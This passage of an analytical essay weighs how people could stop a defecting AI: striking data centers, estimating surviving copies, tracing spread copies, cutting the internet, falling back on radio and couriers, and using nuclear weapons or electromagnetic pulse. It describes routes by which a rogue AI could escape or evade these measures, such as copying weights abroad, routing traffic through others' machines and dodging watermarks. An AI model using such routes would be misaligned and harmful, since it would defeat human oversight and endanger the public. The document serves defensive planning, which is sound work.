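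This is very strong evidence that data centers are vulnerable. Iran did damage without leveling the buildings. A near miss was enough to damage one, and fire and water did some of the harm. Iran also had far less military power than the United States or China. Governments whose crews still operated missiles and aircraft could surely do at least as much damage to any ordinary data center, so in an early defection this option passes the control test fairly easily, at least for sites on a government's own territory. Bombing a data center in another country would be an act of war unless that country agreed to it.

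The strikes give much less reason to think that attacking some data centers would stop work that can move to others. In a statement quoted by Haranas (2026) in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Amazon said most customers had resumed operations in other regions by September, using backups or data they could still copy. Only data that existed nowhere else was permanently lost. Amazon's cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter, bringing its annualized revenue to a record.

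A defecting AI could move more easily than Amazon's customers could. Christian notes that some of them had to wait out the outage because the law required them to keep their data in the country, and the AI would ignore such laws. Its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fit on a few ordinary storage drives, and it could send copies abroad long before anyone fired a missile.

An AI fleeing a bombed data center would still need chips to run on elsewhere. Amazon's customers moved into a global network whose owner wanted to help them, but the AI would have to take over machines that already had other work, and their owners might notice. Justin Copie, who runs one of Amazon's partner companies, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. Striking many places at once would also give the AI less time to move than Amazon's customers had during Iran's attacks,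 when weeks passed between disruptions.

### Treating data centers as military targets

The UAE is now considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were skeptical of the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a year before the strikes. They write that building underground can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center, and could push the cost of a very large one into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

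Their paper proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which each great power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Data centers are the main targets. The paper describes a ladder of escalation that starts with spying and covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks on data centers or nearby power plants, with physical strikes on either only near the top. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, but note that nothing can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. The Gulf strikes suggest that data centers are even more vulnerable than that, since drones were enough.

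The proposal is about stopping a rival's project before it succeeds, which is easier than stopping an AI after it defects. Wrecking the hardware sets the project back because a half-trained model is in one place and cannot do much yet, whereas a finished model may already have copies elsewhere. The same strike could therefore work well against such a project but achieve little against an AI that had been running an army for a year.

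The advice on location applies better here. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centers in remote areas, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. This would help with the relative harm test, because a commander who could destroy a data center without killing people nearby would have less reason to hesitate.

Remoteness could also help the AI, though. A data center in an unpopulated area, with its own gas plant and armed drones around it, could be bombed with less danger to bystanders than one in a suburb, but it would be harder for a utility crew or an angry crowd to enter. Losing it would still hurt the people who depend on its computers, as the banks' customers in the Gulf found out.

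In practice, developers choose data center sites for other reasons. Many of the new data centers Epoch AI tracks are clustered near major power infrastructure and fiber networks in the American Midwest and South.

### If one percent survives

Figures in Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay answering the unplugging objection can be used to estimate what would be left if people managed to destroy almost all AI compute. He assumes that training the first AI with human-level skills takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. The table applies different losses to that number. Karnofsky did not make these calculations.

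| What people destroy or switch off | Share of compute lost | Copies left out of 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every site Epoch AI covered in September 2026 | 44% | 168 million |
| Everything the five biggest owners had at the end of 2025 | 71% | 87 million |
| Nearly everything | 99% | 3 million |
| All but one part in a thousand | 99.9% | 300,000 |

Karnofsky notes that 300 million copies would be more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the American armed forces, so the surviving 1%, or three million copies, would still outnumber them. An H100 chip can do roughly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple calculations per second, enough to run 20 copies on Karnofsky's assumption. Three million copies would need 150,000 such chips, about a tenth of what the largest data center holds today, and perhaps 130 megawatts of power. Real chips run well below their top speed, so the true requirement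 could be several times greater. Even then, people could destroy every giant data center in the world and still lose because they missed a handful of medium-sized ones.

The calculation rests on several guesses. Karnofsky took his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, imagined an AI arriving around 2036, and assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, there would be 30 million copies at first and 300,000 after a 99% loss. The number also depends on training time. If the developer finished training in three months, its machines could run four times as many copies at once as if it had taken a year.

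The assumption that every surviving chip would work for the AI is more doubtful. People would still control some of the chips, and others might be in countries or companies that the AI had never entered. People could use these chips to fight back if they had AI systems they could trust. If the AI controlled only a tenth of the chips that survived a 99% loss, 300,000 copies of it would be left. That many copies could still do a lot of war planning, but people would by then know they were fighting the AI.

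Another argument is that destroying the largest data centers would leave the AI able to think and give orders but unable to train a more capable successor. Thomas writes that training a model today requires all the compute to be in one place, because delays between distant chips slow the work down. Running a finished model takes far less compute. A large one needs several linked chips in a single server, which rules out most home computers but not a small data center. The AI might still be unable to run its own largest models well if they had been designed for big linked clusters.

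Preventing an AI from training a successor is a good reason to destroy the biggest data centers, though a weaker one than it seems. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across more than one data center in 2023, so large-scale training does not strictly need a single site. It does need very fast connections, which an AI in hiding would have trouble keeping. More important, an AI that already ran most of a country's weapons might not need a successor to win.

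The surviving AIs could also become more efficient. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten each year recently. If that continued, the AIs would make up for a 99% loss in about two years. Progress would probably be slower, because part of the gain came from new chips, which the AIs could not easily buy, and the rest came from research that used far more compute than they would have. But Karnofsky expects a large population of AIs to do this kind of research, earn money and rent more machines. He points out that nobody has to show up in person to rent a server from Amazon.

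A 99% loss would therefore give people time. How much they could do with it would depend on whether they could stop the AI from getting new chips and find its remaining copies.

### Finding copies that have spread

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) discuss emergency shutdowns in an appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that has warned for years about losing control of AI. They write that shutting down an AI confined to data centers is "relatively technically straightforward", but they are not sure anyone could shut down an AI that has spread widely across personal computers and other machines outside data centers.

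To shut down a copy, people first have to find the physical machine it is running on. The authors suggest tracing the internet address it communicates from. They also mention watermarks (hidden patterns that developers can build into a model's output) and software that recognizes AI-written text. At best, the copies are running in a few data centers that are easy to locate. If many are instead running on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of computers taken over without their owners' knowledge, tracking the AI down could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

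Each method also has an obvious countermeasure. An AI can route its messages through other people's computers, so that an address leads to an innocent owner. It can avoid producing watermarked text, or have a different model rewrite the text. Investigators would be using computers too, and in Shulman's scenario those might falsely show that all was well. The satellite images that Epoch AI uses would be little help, because they reveal big sites by features such as cooling equipment and cannot show what a chip in an ordinary office building is doing.

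The memory needs of large models make the pessimistic case somewhat less likely for now. Home computers could run small versions of an AI, which could perhaps pass messages or guard copies of the weights, but copies capable of planning a campaign would mostly need servers. There are far fewer servers than home computers, and electricity bills could help searchers find them. This gives some hope that the search would be feasible in late 2026, but less hope each year that smaller models improve.

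Preparing in advance would help more than investigating afterward. Barnett and colleagues give tracking shipments of AI chips from their makers their top readiness rating, which means there is no technological hurdle. A government with good shipping records would at least know where to start looking. Chips that securely report their own location and models that run only on particular hardware both get the lowest rating, for ideas without a working prototype. Tying models to hardware would make a stolen or escaped copy useless elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon because delay will make it harder.

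They also suggest slowing the AI's spread. Cloud providers, online banks and freelancing websites could check that each customer is a real, identified person, which would make it harder for an AI to rent servers or pay helpers. Publicity campaigns could urge people not to cooperate with a rogue AI. Human accomplices could get around the identity checks, as Karnofsky's scenario assumes, but an AI that had to recruit a person for every new server would spread more slowly, and each recruit might report it.

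For an AI that has spread too widely to find, Barnett and colleagues suggest only options for further research: shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, or using cyber weapons that reach almost everywhere. Shutting down parts of the grid would cause all the problems of a blackout, and it would not stop laptops running on batteries or erase copies of the weights on unplugged drives.

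But people might not have to find every copy. A copy that never communicates leaves no trail, but it also cannot send orders to a drone or a factory. To be dangerous it has to communicate, and then people can try to trace it or cut it off.

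## Cutting the internet and other communications

People could cut an AI's communications to keep it from copying itself to new machines and from directing the copies, weapons and human helpers it already had. They could do this without knowing where the copies were, so a cut is most attractive once an AI has spread beyond the data centers that people can find.

Cutting communications would not stop any machine that can work by itself. Under Karnofsky's assumptions from the last section, the largest data center could run about 30 million copies, which could keep working together over the building's own wiring after people cut every outside line. An automated factory could keep building until it ran out of parts, and a drone that can choose its own targets would carry on much as it does under jamming. Armies also have radio and satellite links that bypass the public internet, so a defecting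 force might lose little when the internet went down.

An incomplete cut would hamper an AI's ability to copy itself to other computers much more than its ability to send orders, because a model's weights take far more data than an order does. The table is based on weights of one terabyte (a trillion bytes) and a written order of 1,000 characters.

| Connection still working | Speed | Time to send the weights | Time to send the order |
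|---|---|---|---|
| Data center fiber | 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Instant |
| Good home or satellite connection | 20 megabits per second | Nearly 5 days | Instant |
| Slow satellite link | 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | A tenth of a second |
| Long-range radio carrying data | 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | 8 seconds |

If people left an AI with only the slow links, it could no longer copy its full-size model over the network in any useful time, but it could still tell a depot where to send its drones. It might also get around the copying limit by sending a small model of 10 gigabytes over the slow satellite link, which would take nine days, or by having a human helper carry the full-size weights on a drive. An AI that steered its drones by live video would be hampered more, because each feed needs a few megabits per second.

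### What the internet consists of

The internet consists of many thousands of networks that carry one another's traffic, each run by a phone company, university, cloud provider or other organization. For a message to cross several networks, they have to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, which is called routing. Name lookup turns a name people can remember, such as a company's web address, into the numerical address that machines use.

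Communications networks run on physical equipment. They pass traffic to each other in buildings called exchange points, and undersea cables join the continents. Large companies also have private links between their sites that bypass the public exchanges, and satellites connect places that no cable reaches.

Blocking one of these layers does not necessarily block the others. If name lookup fails, machines that have each other's numerical addresses can still exchange messages over the cables. If a cable breaks, routers send the traffic another way if one exists.

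### Whether one country could shut it all down

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers whether the United States could shut down the global internet on its own and at short notice. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe, so he considers measures with enormous side effects and leaves out local ones such as isolating a single network.

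To shut down routing, the US government would have to gain control of nearly all the largest backbone providers at the same time. These companies' networks carry traffic worldwide, and most of the companies are probably outside the United States. The providers would also have to be able to stop traffic quickly, and the AI would have to be unable to set up fast routes through smaller or private networks. Vermeer thinks this last condition may be especially unrealistic. He also expects that monitoring systems would detect the disruption and that some networks would automatically start to reverse it.

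Name lookup looks easier to shut down, at least politically. Twelve organizations run the servers at the top of the system, nine based in the United States and three in allied countries. The US government would still need control of all twelve at once. Even then, most lookups would keep working for about a day, because many other computers keep copies of the records. After that, the shutdown would hinder the AI only if it needed names. Vermeer doubts that it would, because he regards name lookup as "a solution to a human problem".

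Disconnecting the physical equipment would be more robust, but there is far too much of it. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned as of early 2025. Traffic is spread unevenly among them, so closing a minority of them could cause severe disruption. A complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every country, and he judges it physically impossible in the time available. Even then, private links, satellites and the networks inside each country would remain. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of the internet traffic between continents, so the remaining intercontinental links would be badly overloaded, but this would hinder an AI sending orders much less than a bank or a video service.

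Vermeer concludes that a shutdown at any layer would at best "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. People would still have to find and remove the copies without using the internet. The shutdown would have to last until they finished, because any copy they missed could start spreading again once the connections came back.

Vermeer also considers specialized AI tools that would hunt the rogue AI from machine to machine and delete it. In the sequence he sketches, these tools run before the shutdown, presumably because they need the network too. He calls them highly speculative and notes that a tool independent enough to succeed might be hard to control. If AIs defected late, as in the scenario Shulman describes, people would have no AI they could trust with the job.

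The paper makes a strong case against a global shutdown ordered from Washington. Its case is weaker against several governments each acting at home under a plan made in advance, and Vermeer thinks authorities would have to rely on that approach instead.

### How capable the AI would have to be

Some of Vermeer's doubts depend on the AI being very capable, but an AI would need very little ability to do without name lookup. A program can keep a list of numerical addresses, and file-sharing software has passed such lists from computer to computer for decades. Any AI that prepared for a cut would presumably do the same.

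An AI that had not prepared would have more trouble, because most of the software around it finds other computers by name. On May 5, 2026, the registry for Germany's .de web addresses made a mistake while replacing its security keys. Computers around the world that check those keys then rejected every lookup for a .de address. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026), a review for the internet company Cloudflare, reports that pages failed to load, email bounced and apps timed out. An AI on rented servers could lose its login, payment and storage services in the same way. This would slow it down and perhaps make it lose some machines, but the people hunting it would lose the same services.

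To get around a shutdown, even a very intelligent AI would need a physical path and control of the equipment along it, much of which would belong to companies that a government had just ordered to cut service. It would need either access to a great many networks it had hacked beforehand, or people or robots who could install new links. An AI that defected early would probably have neither, but it would not need to hack the phone companies' networks if it already ran them.

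Vermeer's objection about routing therefore depends mostly on an AI's access, which people can limit. A country that kept AI out of the software that manages its networks would have a much better chance of making a shutdown work. It would also pass the control test more easily, since the equipment would still respond to engineers' commands.

### Countries that have cut themselves off

Some governments routinely cut their own networks. Ohlsen counts ten shutdowns in Sudan between April 13 and 23, 2026, each lasting about three and a half hours, to stop students from cheating in national exams. According to Cloudflare, Ugandan authorities ordered a nationwide shutdown before the presidential election in January. A government can therefore cut a national network and restore it within hours.

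Iran's shutdowns lasted much longer. The government cut the country off on January 8, 2026, during mass protests, and began to restore access later that month. It cut access again on February 28, after American and Israeli airstrikes began, and kept the internet down until May 26, 88 days by Ohlsen's count. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) used daily scans to count the devices in Iran still visible from abroad. The number fell from about 935,000 before the January shutdown to 10,000 or 11,000, about 1% of the earlier figure, at the lowest sustained level of the second shutdown.

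Researchers also probed one address in every publicly announced block of Iranian addresses, and 96.9% of the blocks discarded the probes without replying. This figure overstates how complete the cut was, because an address can be silent for ordinary reasons such as a firewall. After the government restored access, the same kind of test still reached only about 10.5% of the blocks, up from about 2% during the shutdown.

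The state needed some of what stayed up, including its backbone network and the core of the mobile phone system. Other Iranian services never lost their connection because they reached the world through foreign companies. About 98% of the routes to one large content-delivery company bypassed Iran's gateways, and an Iranian video company kept five of its 15 address blocks partly connected through a foreign network. These gaps existed even though Iran's system for controlling international traffic was unusually centralized.

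The government also deliberately left gaps in the shutdown. Madory's *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026) describes special SIM cards that gave officials, state media figures and allies of the government unfiltered access. State-backed phone companies later began selling such access to a limited group, and the permitted traffic grew steadily. An AI could take over an approved account or have a human helper buy one. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) suggests that many small messages can get through even when traffic is below 1% of its earlier level, since a Bitcoin payment, like an order to a drone, takes very little data. But the payments might have come mainly from people with permitted access.

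The speed of a shutdown also matters, because a model's weights could be copied abroad before it is complete. In January, Iran took more than two hours to stop its international traffic, according to Madory's *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (2026). In two hours, a single fiber line at the speed in the table could carry nine copies of the weights.

The second Iranian shutdown also left the domestic network running. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), by a group that monitors Iran's internet, reports that services inside the country were barely disrupted at first. An AI already on Iranian servers could have kept coordinating with copies of itself there. To stop it, the government would have had to shut down the domestic network too. The government did shut down that network in January, apparently in haste, and was restoring some domestic access by January 18, according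 to IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), from an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech.

Afghanistan's shutdown in 2025 was more complete but much shorter. At about 5 p.m. on September 29, the Taliban government shut down the national fiber network, and for 48 hours people had no internet, mobile calls or text messages. Belson (2025), in *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*, found that web traffic from the country dropped to zero. Two-thirds of the country's announced address blocks disappeared from the world's routing tables in the first 20 minutes. By the end of the day, only eight small blocks were left, which appeared to connect through networks in Pakistan and the United States.

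These cases show that a government can cut off almost all of a country's ordinary users, and keep them offline for months if it accepts the damage. They are weaker evidence that the United States could do it, since American networks belong to many private companies and have many more connections abroad. Iran and Afghanistan also did not have to deal with network equipment that disobeyed.

Cutting internet links at the border might be most useful to a country that the AI had not yet entered. This would make it much harder for the AI to send its weights in, while people could still organize over a domestic network. But that network would need preparation. Filterwatch's *Under Fire* (2026) reports that physical damage disrupted Iran's domestic network in late March, and that sudden demand repeatedly overloaded domestic services.

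Cutting the internet would do much less against an army that was already attacking. Madory cites researcher Sara Bazoobandi's argument that Iran's blackout never meaningfully limited its adversaries' military capabilities. American and Israeli aircraft did not need Iran's internet, and a defecting force with its own radios and satellites might not need its country's internet either.

### Fighting without the same networks

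People would need communications at least as badly as the AI would. They would have to warn the public, send crews to power stations, compare reports of where copies of the AI were running, and decide what to do next. Shutting down the internet would make all of this harder. It would also cause suffering, which a later section covers.

The AI might also cope better than people with a loss of communications. Copies of the same model with the same information and instructions will often reach the same decision, so they could stay roughly coordinated without exchanging messages. This advantage would shrink as the copies received different information. People can prepare too, by agreeing in advance what each power station, army unit or town should do if communications fail. They are also already almost everywhere, and neighbors can talk without any equipment.

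Afghanistan's internet shutdown shows the confusion a cut can cause when nobody has prepared for it. The authorities gave the public no warning, according to *Out of reach* (2025), a briefing paper by the United Nations mission there (UNAMA) that draws on interviews with 111 people. One journalist asked government departments for the reason and found that they had been told about the cut but not why it was happening. Rumors spread that American forces had landed at Bagram airport or that there had been a coup, and another journalist told the UN that some members of the authorities had tried to flee. Telephones were no help because they often share fiber lines with the internet, according to The Express Tribune.

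#### Radio

The Afghan police fell back on high-frequency radio, which can cover hundreds of kilometers without any equipment between the two sets. UN staff also used radio and limited satellite links. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that Pakistan's diplomatic missions arranged satellite phones. Radio is probably the best general substitute for the internet because it is fast enough for sending orders, and people can store sets and batteries for years.

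But nobody was trying to jam the Afghan police or impersonate their officers. An AI could listen to unencrypted radio traffic, locate the transmitters and imitate a commander's voice. People could check orders against printed codes, if someone had distributed the codes before the cut. Jamming would be harder to counter, although an AI could not easily jam every frequency over a whole country, and jamming would reveal where its transmitters were.

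Broadcast radio would help humans reach the public. Afghan FM and television stations that did not depend on the internet stayed on the air, but they struggled to gather news, and one station ran old programs. In Iran, a group sends data to ordinary satellite television receivers, and viewers save it on a USB stick and pass it on. The group estimated that it had about three million active users in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *How Iranians are communicating through internet blackout* (2026). A system like this could send instructions, maps or new codes to many people at once, though they could not reply. Humans would also have to keep control of the satellite and the station transmitting to it.

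#### Couriers

The Afghan police also sent messages by motorcycle. A nurse in Laghman province did the same when her hospital needed urgent help, and told the UN that delivery sometimes took hours or a full day. If a trip takes six hours, an order and its reply take twelve, so a commander can complete only two exchanges a day with each unit.

Couriers may be fast enough for some of the work. A crew that has to disconnect a data center needs one order, and the building will not move before the order arrives. Couriers are far too slow for use against drones that move every hour. They could also make radio more trustworthy by carrying the paper codes. An AI cannot jam messages carried by motorcycle, though it could attack the rider.

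#### Separate military lines

Military lines that avoid the public internet would be faster than couriers and harder to overhear than radio, but these shutdowns provide little evidence of how well they would work. Belson notes that after an earlier regional cut in Kandahar, the Taliban restored direct connections for banks, customs offices and other key institutions. Military officials in Iran reportedly kept full internet access. Both examples show that a government can reserve connections for itself, but they don't show that it could keep an AI off those connections.

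If AI ran the armed forces, the military network might be the first one people lost, because the AI would already be using it to direct weapons. People could trust only lines that ran on equipment no AI managed. Field telephones would work over short distances, since they need only wire and batteries. A national system of such lines would take years to build and be expensive to maintain for an emergency that might never come.

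Whether a cut would harm the AI more than it harms people therefore depends on preparation and timing. If an AI defected early, it would need the internet to reach rented servers, steal money and recruit helpers, and people with radios, paper codes and standing instructions could keep working after a cut. If it defected late, it could run its army over its own communication links, while people without the internet might be unable to organize against it.

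## Nuclear weapons and electromagnetic pulse

Governments are automating many of their weapons, but seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have said people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. After a late defection, these could therefore be the most powerful force people still held, and perhaps the only one able to get past an army guarding the AI's data centers.

People could use nuclear weapons to destroy a site directly, or set one off high above the ground to produce a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of electromagnetic energy that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Either use would require the weapons to still work when people gave the order.

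### Whether nuclear forces would still obey

To use a nuclear weapon, a government needs information about what is happening, a leader who can decide, a way to send the order, and crews and equipment that can carry it out. In the United States, much of this equipment is old, and people still operate much of it. The Minuteman III, the country's land-based missile, entered service in 1970, and one of the systems that carried orders used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Two Air Force officers sit in each underground launch center, connected to their missiles by military lines separate from the public internet. Sailors launch the submarine missiles, and pilots fly the bombers.

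The age of this equipment is an advantage. No AI wrote its original software, so the hidden subversion that Shulman describes would have to come in through later updates or repairs.

Modernization is gradually removing this advantage. The Air Force is developing a new missile, Sentinel, to replace the Minuteman III. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that the United States is also modernizing the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders, and that early warning is already semi-automated. In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was entering nuclear systems before anyone had built the safeguards to manage it. It wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct a new round of fail-safe reviews, which look for ways a weapon could go off by mistake or without authority.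 New software could be as trustworthy as old software if people wrote and checked it without depending on AI, but that will become harder as AI takes over more programming.

#### What the promises cover

American policy protects the president's decision to use nuclear weapons from AI more clearly than it protects the information behind that decision. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The same policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, as the advocacy group Encode noted in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases,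 both in informing the president's decisions and in carrying them out, but it did not define how much of the informing a person has to do.

China has made similar commitments. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made that statement together before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024). A white paper from China's State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), calls for human control of all relevant weapons systems and for humans to bear ultimate responsibility.

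In Britain, only the prime minister can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, according to the UK Government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025). At least one of the country's four missile submarines is always at sea, at several days' notice to fire. This delay would slow a response but give people time to check whether an order was real. In *Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, defense minister Luke Pollard promised that people would keep political control of the weapons however the country used AI in its strategic systems, but he declined to give details.

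All these promises address the danger that a machine might launch a weapon when no person wanted it to. After a defection, people would need to be able to launch one even if the AI tried to stop them. A launch system that required both a president's approval and communications maintained by AI could satisfy all these governments' statements about the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would still fail the control test, because the AI could block the order. An AI that ran the early-warning system could also mislead the president about who was attacking.

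The promises are also loose. The Arms Control Association found that there were no agreed definitions or limits on AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice. Governments have reasons to want more AI in these systems. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation could make nuclear threats more effective, which might tempt a leader to give up some control.

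#### Whether the weapons would survive

Even an obedient nuclear force is useful only if it survives until people decide to use it. Governments rely on submarines for this because they are hard to find. Shulman told Patel that AI might change that, because better analysis of sensor data could locate all the submarines, allowing an attacker to strike them first, and could also find the trucks that some countries use to move their missiles. He was describing an AI that lends its skills to a friendly country, but a defecting navy could use the same information.

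Shulman raised this possibility in 2023 but cited no evidence that any navy could do it. Software can find only submarines that some sensor has picked up, and the ocean is large and noisy. Still, analysts take the general problem seriously. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) includes among the risks it assesses the credibility of a second strike, a country's ability to hit back after a surprise attack. A country that relies entirely on submarines to deliver its nuclear weapons, as Britain does, would have the most to lose.

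Everyone knows where the silos for land-based missiles are, but an attacker would have to destroy hundreds of them. Since fiscal year 2017, Congress has required the Air Force to keep at least 400 of these missiles deployed, and it has now written that minimum into the US Code, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The Federation considers the number arbitrary, but a large crewed force on land has some value as insurance against an AI that can find submarines.

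In late 2026, American, Chinese and British nuclear forces would probably pass the control test. The crews are human, much of the American equipment predates modern AI, and no AI controls a navy that could hunt submarines. Whether they would still pass in a late defection depends mostly on decisions governments are making now about the replacement systems.

### What the pulse does

In a HEMP, gamma rays from the explosion hit the upper atmosphere and knock electrons loose. The Earth's magnetic field makes these electrons curve, and as they curve they give off an extremely strong radio pulse. People on the ground would feel no blast or heat.

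The pulse has three parts. The first lasts less than a millionth of a second and does most of the direct damage to electronics. The second resembles lightning. The third is much slower and disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long power lines and can overheat the large transformers connected to them. Solar storms have a similar effect, and in March 1989 one blacked out Quebec for about nine hours.

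The fast part of the pulse damages electronics because any piece of metal acts as an antenna. Vermeer's RAND paper on a global internet shutdown uses a standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter. At that strength, a one-centimeter wire would pick up 500 volts, which could be enough to destroy the small components attached to it. Longer wires pick up more, so a device on a long cable is in more danger than one that is unplugged. A more powerful bomb does not help much, because the peak levels off above a certain explosive power.

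Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts its strength by a factor of ten, so the one-centimeter wire would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Brick and concrete protect less, but still significantly. Surge protectors also help, and many modern devices have some protection against static electricity, though the amount varies widely and is hard to predict.

Vermeer suspects that their materials and design may shield large computing facilities especially well. If so, a HEMP could wreck the power grid but leave the chips inside a data center working. The data center would then keep running on its generators after the homes around it lost power, as in any other blackout. The pulse might also damage the generators' controls or the cooling equipment, which would stop the chips for a while, but nobody knows how often that would happen.

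### How many explosions it would take

A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but the pulse is below half its peak strength over most of that area. Vermeer estimates that it would exceed three-quarters of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of South Korea. He derived this figure from a published map of field strengths, so it is approximate. The table shows what his estimate implies, and the last row extends his arithmetic to the whole world.

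| Area to cover at high strength | Size in square kilometers | Explosions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | About 8 million | 50 to 100 |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million | 150 |
| All of the world's land | 150 million | 1,500 |

Vermeer calls the 150 explosions an extreme notional example. An AI's computers would not be spread evenly over the land, so people who knew where the computers were could cover far less of it. But people would mainly want a pulse that covers whole continents if they did not know where the computers were, and then a tenth of the land might be too little.

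The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one leaves the upper atmosphere electrically charged, which weakens the next pulse until the air recovers. Nobody knows how long that takes. An AI that survived the first explosion could use the interval to switch off and disconnect spare machines. This might save some of them, since being powered affects how badly a device is damaged.

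### When a pulse would be worth using

Vermeer argues that HEMP would be viable only if four conditions were met. The pulse would have to damage the electronics that matter enough, and there would have to be enough suitable weapons. The attack would have to hurt the AI's ability to achieve its aims more than it hurt people's efforts to survive. Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from striking back.

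#### Damage to electronics

Real devices differ in their wiring, shielding and position, and Vermeer concludes that nobody can know what a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would do to them without setting one off. Governments have some experience from early Cold War tests, but people have interpreted the results in very different ways.

In July 1962, the United States exploded a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific. In Honolulu, some strings of streetlights failed and burglar alarms went off, but most of the city kept its power. *Nuclear EMP Attack Scenarios and Combined-Arms Cyber Warfare* (Pry, 2017), a report to a US commission on electromagnetic pulse, quotes a Chinese military article that overstates the damage, saying the pulse overloaded the power grid in Honolulu, 1,400 kilometers away. The mild damage is not very reassuring today, because electronics in 1962 were much less delicate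 and Honolulu was a long way from the explosion. Still, the test does little to support Pry's picture of whole nations collapsing.

An electromagnetic pulse might do less damage to a defecting army than to a city. The Pentagon has had standards for shielding critical systems for decades, so some of the AI's equipment could be better protected than anything civilians own. Most cheap drones have no such shielding, and those caught in the open might well fail, but drones stored in closed metal containers would have a good chance of surviving. A fiber-optic drone's control cable is glass and would not pick up the pulse, though the electronics at either end could.

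Satellites might be the most exposed. Radiation from the 1962 test damaged several over the following months, including Telstar 1, an early communications satellite. A large series of explosions today would probably ruin many satellites in low orbits. Their loss would seriously disrupt both a force that depended on satellite control links and the people who had turned to satellite phones after the internet went down.

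#### Enough weapons

At one explosion per launcher, the United States, Russia and China could each cover a tenth of the world's land, but none of them could cover all of it. The Arms Control Association counts fewer than 800 strategic launchers each in the United States and Russia in 2026, an estimated 550 in China, and about 96 in France and Britain combined. The United States also has many old warheads that it has yet to dismantle. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* reports that the country dismantled more than 1,000 warheads a year on average in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023.

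According to Vermeer, a stored warhead is usable only if it has a suitable design and a missile that can carry it to the right place. He assumes that the United States has enough such weapons, or could get enough, to cover a small number of known locations, such as all of one country's data centers. Covering the world would be much more doubtful, and a government that used 150 weapons this way would have fewer left to deter anyone else.

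#### Harm to the AI and harm to people

HEMP does worst on the relative harm test, which closely follows Vermeer's condition. Buildings block the parts of the pulse that would damage chips. Nothing comparable protects the power grid, whose long lines collect the slow part of the pulse, and a large transformer can take a year or more to replace. A government can restore power that it cut on purpose, but it might not be able to restore power after a HEMP.

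The grid's failure would eventually hurt an AI that was not self-sufficient, but people need water and medicine within days. A later section covers estimates of how many would die. The survivors would also have to hunt the AI's remaining copies with fewer working computers, radios and trucks. Vermeer warns that an AI with shielded robots or backups might recover while people could no longer respond.

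The test gives a different result if the AI is close to winning anyway and depends on unshielded machines and the public grid. Those conditions might hold early in a defection, but at that stage people could also send a crew to disconnect the data center. By the time people have lost every less destructive option, the AI would probably have its own power supply and some shielding.

#### Retaliation

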